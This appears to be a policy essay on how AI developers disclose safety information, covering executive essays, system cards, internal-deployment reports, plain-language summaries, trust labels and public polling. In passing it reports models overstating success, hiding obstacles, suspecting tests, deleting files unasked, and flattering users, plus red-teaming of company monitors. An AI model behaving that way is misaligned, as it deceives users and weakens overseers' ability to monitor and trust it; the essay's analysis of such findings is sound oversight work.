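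### The executive essay as a form of disclosure

Amodei's essay reached far more people than a system card usually does. Semblen found that 31 of the news outlets it follows had covered the story by the next day. The essay is long, but readers can follow its main argument without knowing what a benchmark is. Few people would finish a system card as long as the one for Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei also explained why a company might hold back a model, which matters to people who have no use for test scores.

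But specialists can question the results in a system card, while the essay contained almost nothing they could check. Outsiders can't observe when Anthropic starts pretraining, how well its unreleased filters work or which models its staff can use. Amodei also promised that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to that belief or what evidence would persuade it.

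California's disclosure law lets a company that postpones a release postpone its public report too. Anthropic's confidential summaries to the state might cover the model whose use by staff is restricted, but the public won't see them.

There are still reasons to believe the basic facts. Jacob Young, another commenter on LessWrong, thought an employee would probably speak up if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic is also a listed company now, and investors can sue over materially false statements. These pressures discourage a plain lie, such as announcing a delay while training continues. They discourage vague language much less, because it is hard to prove that filters described only as below "the standard" had actually met it.

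Anthropic could make such an essay more useful by publishing a page of facts alongside it. The page could identify the models by name or code name and list when each delay began, which test prompted it and what result would end it. Some details of the filters would help attackers, but publishing the share of harmful requests a filter must catch would reveal little about how to get past it. The embedded evaluators could then confirm the dates and results without publishing the rest. Amodei offered no such arrangement for January, when Anthropic will judge for itself whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training.

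## What people without technical training can be told, and whether it builds trust

Most people could have understood a short list of Anthropic's November delays, and publishing one would not have helped attackers. But companies also know some things that would be dangerous to publish, and many others that few outsiders could interpret. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a proposal for measuring how AI affects people, points out that developers usually report test results as rankings, overall scores or technical papers. Parents, teachers and doctors are unlikely to consult any of these when deciding whether to use a system.

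### What to publish, what to delay and what to show an auditor

A company can usually tell the public who tested a model, how long the testers had, what the model failed at, who approved the release and what the company still doesn't know. For example, Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, with high-volume access for only two of them, and a reader can see that this was a short time without knowing how the testing was done.

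People without technical training can understand a plain-language disclosure, though, and still not know how well any model did. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consists of readable answers to a questionnaire for AI developers. Asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, OpenAI answered "yes". Asked how it measures risk, it listed several methods, such as counting how often a model's answers trigger a flag and asking experts for their judgement. It gave no figures in that answer and directed readers to its system cards and research.

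A company can usually publish sensitive information later or in less detail, so it has no good reason to keep the whole subject secret. If it keeps its test questions secret, it can still describe the test, publish the score and show a few questions it no longer uses. It has to keep a software flaw secret only until someone repairs it. For trade secrets, a delay of a few months may be enough.

Some details are too sensitive to publish, such as exactly how a company's monitoring works and where it fails. A regulator or auditor can examine those details and tell the public what they conclude. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports wide agreement among researchers that deeper access lets outsiders examine a company more closely, and that secure facilities can provide that access with limited loss of security. It also notes that what companies have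 put in place falls short of what such facilities could do.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that an outside reviewer could also give a detailed private report to the company's board, or to another oversight body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because this is less risky than publishing it. The public would benefit only if the people who received the report acted on it.

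### Models at work inside the company

It is especially hard to decide what to publish about the models a company uses itself, because customers never see that work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists disclosures about models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's own AI research, development or computer systems. It also includes models on public sale, while other researchers count only those that nobody outside the company can use. The broader scope is sensible, because a model that customers use to write emails could also be producing the training data for its successor.

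They sorted the disclosures into four categories, each with its own benefits and risks.

| Category | What a company would disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on a few tests of AI research, and how much computing power they use | Outsiders can notice sudden jumps in ability and judge how fast AI is taking over AI research | Rivals could learn the company's plans, or speed up their own work in response |
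| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many of the changes to the training process experts review | Outsiders can judge how much damage an accident could do | The company could reveal valuable methods or attract bad publicity |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards, the company's attempts to defeat them, and the results of misalignment tests | Outside experts can find weaknesses, and others get some assurance | Attackers or a misaligned model could learn how to avoid the safeguards |
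| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how staff report problems, and how often the company reviews its rules | Outsiders can check whether the rules cover the main dangers | The company might avoid looking for problems it would have to publish, or use laxer rivals as an excuse |

For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend a general summary for the public and a detailed report for auditors and regulators. They also say that a company can be fairly open about the training that shapes a model's behaviour, but that details of particular filters and monitors could help someone get past them.

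That approach works well for security and trade secrets but less well for embarrassing information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could agree to keep unflattering findings about a company's governance confidential so that the company would be more open with them. Reviewers might learn more that way, but the public often has good reason to know about practices that would embarrass a company.

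A reviewer could at least publish how many serious problems they found and how many the company had fixed. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses. People without technical training can understand that summary, and it gives attackers no details they could use.

If a company won't publish the whole list, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

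- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

Most people could understand the answers. The question about expert review may be the most useful, because a company could answer it with a number and readers could see whether it fell from one report to the next.

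Charnock and colleagues would prefer a separate report to a section in each system card. The report would come out at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the cards can leave out internal work unrelated to a release. A cancelled model such as GPT-6.1 Astra might stay in use inside a company without ever getting a card.

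The main weakness of such reports, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, is that outsiders can't easily check them. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold a false statement against them. That seems too optimistic, since a written record helps only if somebody eventually learns the truth. More encouragingly, they report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

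### One sentence about GPT-6 Astra, rewritten

In its one-page overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, Sol. The sentence is accurate. But a reader without technical training can't tell from it what a flag is, how often Astra received one or why the result might be misleading. OpenAI published the missing facts in the system card, so it could have written a clearer version without disclosing anything new:

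> OpenAI took 54,218 past computer tasks from its own staff and had Astra and the older model, Sol, each redo the last step in a simulation. Another AI program then looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored files without asking. It found some in about 6 of every 10,000 tasks for Astra and 13 of every 10,000 for Sol. It found smaller faults, such as overstating success, in about 1,360 of every 10,000 tasks for Astra and 1,950 for Sol. These figures may understate how badly Astra behaves in real use. In about 960 of every 10,000 tasks, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. Its reasoning is also harder to check than Sol's, so the program may have missed more of its misbehaviour. When customers let Astra use tools, OpenAI runs a monitoring program that can stop a task, but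 it can miss things too.

This version is about seven times as long as OpenAI's sentence, mostly because it explains what happened. It includes the rates because a comparison means little without them, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's omitted obstacles. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people who have difficulty with numbers understand risks better from absolute rates than from relative ones, and from "3 out of 10" than from "30%". Using 10,000 tasks throughout also lets readers compare the figures without arithmetic.

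A rate also helps readers estimate what the result could mean for them. A programmer who gives the model 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, gives it 5,000 tasks a year. At the rates in the simulation, that person would see about three serious flags a year with Astra and about seven with Sol. The estimate is rough because the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI considers the simulation a better guide to internal use than to customer use.

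The rewritten version should include the smaller faults because they are common. OpenAI left them out of the overview, although they had also become less frequent. Someone who read only about the serious flags might conclude that Astra almost never does anything wrong, but the checking program found some fault in roughly one task in seven.

The rewritten version still leaves a lot out, including how OpenAI checked that the simulation was realistic. OpenAI showed another model the original and simulated work and asked which was real. For Astra, it chose the simulated work 42.6% of the time, where a perfect imitation would be chosen half the time. That is fairly good evidence of realism, but explaining it would take another paragraph and wouldn't change what most readers should conclude. The rewritten version does have to keep the doubt about whether the tested model recognized the test, because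 that could change their conclusion.

### What short cards and labels do to readers

A shorter document can help people use what a company discloses. Bogucka and colleagues compared an illustrated card with a full report containing similar information. Their 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who broadly matched the US population in age, sex and race. Each person read a card about one of two invented supermarket systems and a report about the other, then wrote an email recommending or opposing each. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. Two of the researchers scored the emails out of five without knowing which document the writer had used.

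Members of the public scored 2.9 on average with the card and 1.9 with the report. They also finished about a minute sooner with the card, and 70% preferred it. That is a large improvement, although the researchers were evaluating their own design. Even with the card, the average email scored just below the middle of the scale. Some participants found the card too simple, and one developer felt that something might be missing.

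The scores measured how well people used the information, not whether they made the right recommendation or how much they trusted the system. Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared long and short model cards. People without technical training found the short card easier to understand, but it made them see the AI as slightly less trustworthy. A company that only wanted to be trusted might therefore prefer the long card, even though it was harder to understand.

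Researchers have also tested certification labels, which show that a system has met a standard without explaining the evidence. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. They used an existing Swiss label for digital services, which a company earns by satisfying outside auditors on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants judged AI systems both with and without the label, in low-stakes uses such as recommending music and high-stakes ones such as diagnosing illness. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees strongly preferred independent audits. The label could ease their worries about privacy, but it did less to ease worries about how well the system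 worked.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three newer experiments, which also found that labels affect trust. The labels increased both trust and people's intention to use an AI system, and those that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than plain ones. But people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled systems less, so one company's label could hurt its competitors. The first experiment had a small, unrepresentative sample of 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, two thirds of whom lived in Germany.

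Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, asked 100 people to judge fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness from low to high. The higher the rating, the more people trusted a product and the more they thought it was worth. They judged products without a label about the same as those with a middle rating. A company whose product would get a low rating would therefore do better to leave the label off, unless the law required one.

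*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advisers, describes work from 2008 and 2024 in which labels made no difference to trust. It also describes a theory that labels stop increasing trust once a product seems trustworthy enough.

The experiments with certification labels used imaginary products or short scenarios, so there was no real system that participants could be right or wrong to trust. They can show that a label increases trust, but not whether it raises trust in systems that deserve it and lowers trust in those that don't.

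Suppose that 70 of 100 AI products are safe, and that auditors give a label to 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones. Then 69 products have the label, and 63 of those, or 91%, are safe. Of the 31 without it, only seven are safe. People who trust labelled products more will usually be right to do so. If companies can instead award themselves the label, all 100 products may have it, and only 70% of the labelled ones are safe. People may trust the label just as much, even though it no longer helps them identify safe products.

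A label can also reduce trust without improving anyone's judgement. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of British adults, found that people thought the same news-style article about a public policy was less accurate when a label disclosed that AI had written it. The label had little effect on their other views.

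Even an accurate warning may not protect people from the fault it describes. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no label, another saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI, a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

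The notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The warning about flattery reduced people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its competence by 0.11. If trust follows a bell curve, the 0.18 drop means that about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

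But the warning didn't reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, because the 95% range for how far the warning reduced people's belief that they were right extended to 0.19, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. Still, warning people that flattery can hurt them seems to protect them much less than Ibrahim and colleagues think lawmakers have assumed. The researchers concluded that such warnings could give "a false sense of protection" and that companies should improve the models themselves.

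Disclosing a model's faults in a safety summary may not stop people from trusting it too much. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes fails to mention obstacles, but a user who knows this may still believe the model's next report that mentions none. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that general warnings fail partly because people don't think the danger applies to them. A specific instruction, such as asking the model to list every file it couldn't open, might work better, but this would need testing.

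### Whom people want to test AI

Polls suggest that Americans want someone other than the developer to test AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy organisation. In the survey, 72% of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. The figures add up to more than 100%, so many people evidently wanted more than one kind of tester. The survey also found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

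Support for publishing the results is even broader. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted to require companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before those systems went into use. Few of them would probably read a system card, but they could still benefit from its publication because journalists and researchers would read it for them.

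Other survey answers suggest that many people would be sceptical of a company's own results, though wanting an outside tester doesn't show this by itself. In the same poll, 43% thought that rules drafted by the AI industry were designed mainly to benefit companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. In 2026, Gallup reported from a survey with Bentley University that most Americans had little or no trust in how businesses use AI, and that this trust had declined.

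Government testers may not be able to rely on public confidence either. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. This was a reversal, so confidence in official tests may depend partly on which party is in power. This may help explain why independent experts were so much more popular than the government in the 2025 survey.

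Learning more about AI hasn't made people trust it more. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults in June, found that 68% considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. Trust stayed low and hardly changed. Clearer explanations from companies may not increase trust either, but they could still help people decide when to rely on a model and when to check its work, which matters more.

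### Whether plain summaries become advertising

A company that writes a short summary has to choose what to leave out. If a good label makes people more willing to use a product and pay more for it, the company has a financial reason to write a flattering summary, whether or not its model has improved. It can do this without lying. OpenAI's overview of Astra, for example, was accurate but left out some awkward results. OpenAI did disclose in it that Astra was harder to monitor, which it wouldn't have done in a pure advertisement.

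Having outsiders check what companies publish could help the public trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes growing public suspicion of "safety-washing", in which companies exaggerate how safe they are, and argues that auditors could verify their claims. The *Third-party compliance reviews* paper adds that companies are more likely to follow their own safety rules if an outsider will check. An auditor could also examine evidence that a company can't publish and check whether the public summary matches it.

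But an auditor who only checked that every sentence was true would have approved the Astra overview. Auditors also need to look for omissions, which is much easier if someone has decided in advance what a summary must include. Food labels work this way, so a manufacturer has to list the sugar even when there is a lot of it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* proposes a similar "nutrition label" for AI, with links to the measurements, transcripts and reliability checks behind it.

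For a new model, the required contents could include the worst result from any outside tester, every safety test on which the model did worse than its predecessor, and anything the testers had no time to check. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to mention UK AISI's simulated attacks in the overview. Readers would then have known that a serious outside test had gone badly, though that wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI came closer to this standard in November, when it put GPT-6.2 Astra's main faults in the summary at the start of the card.

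If companies must publish failures, they can avoid bad results by running fewer or easier tests. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that public disclosure could discourage companies from examining their own governance. Letting outsiders choose some of the tests would help, as would publishing the number of tests a company planned but didn't run.

In interviews about AI labels reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many people liked the idea of a central body issuing the labels, but some were sceptical of AI or of regulation in general. A company can use an auditor's approval as advertising, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a favourable audit could even help a company defend itself in court. If companies can publish good audits and keep bad ones secret, readers will see mostly good ones, even if the auditors are honest. The company and the auditor should therefore agree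 before the work starts that the main findings will be published.

Outside checkers could also make sure that corrections reach people who read only the summary. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on several health tests because it had set up the original evaluations incorrectly. It recorded the correction at the top of the system card, where specialists would find it. The one-page overview didn't include health scores, but if it had, most readers would have needed the correction there.
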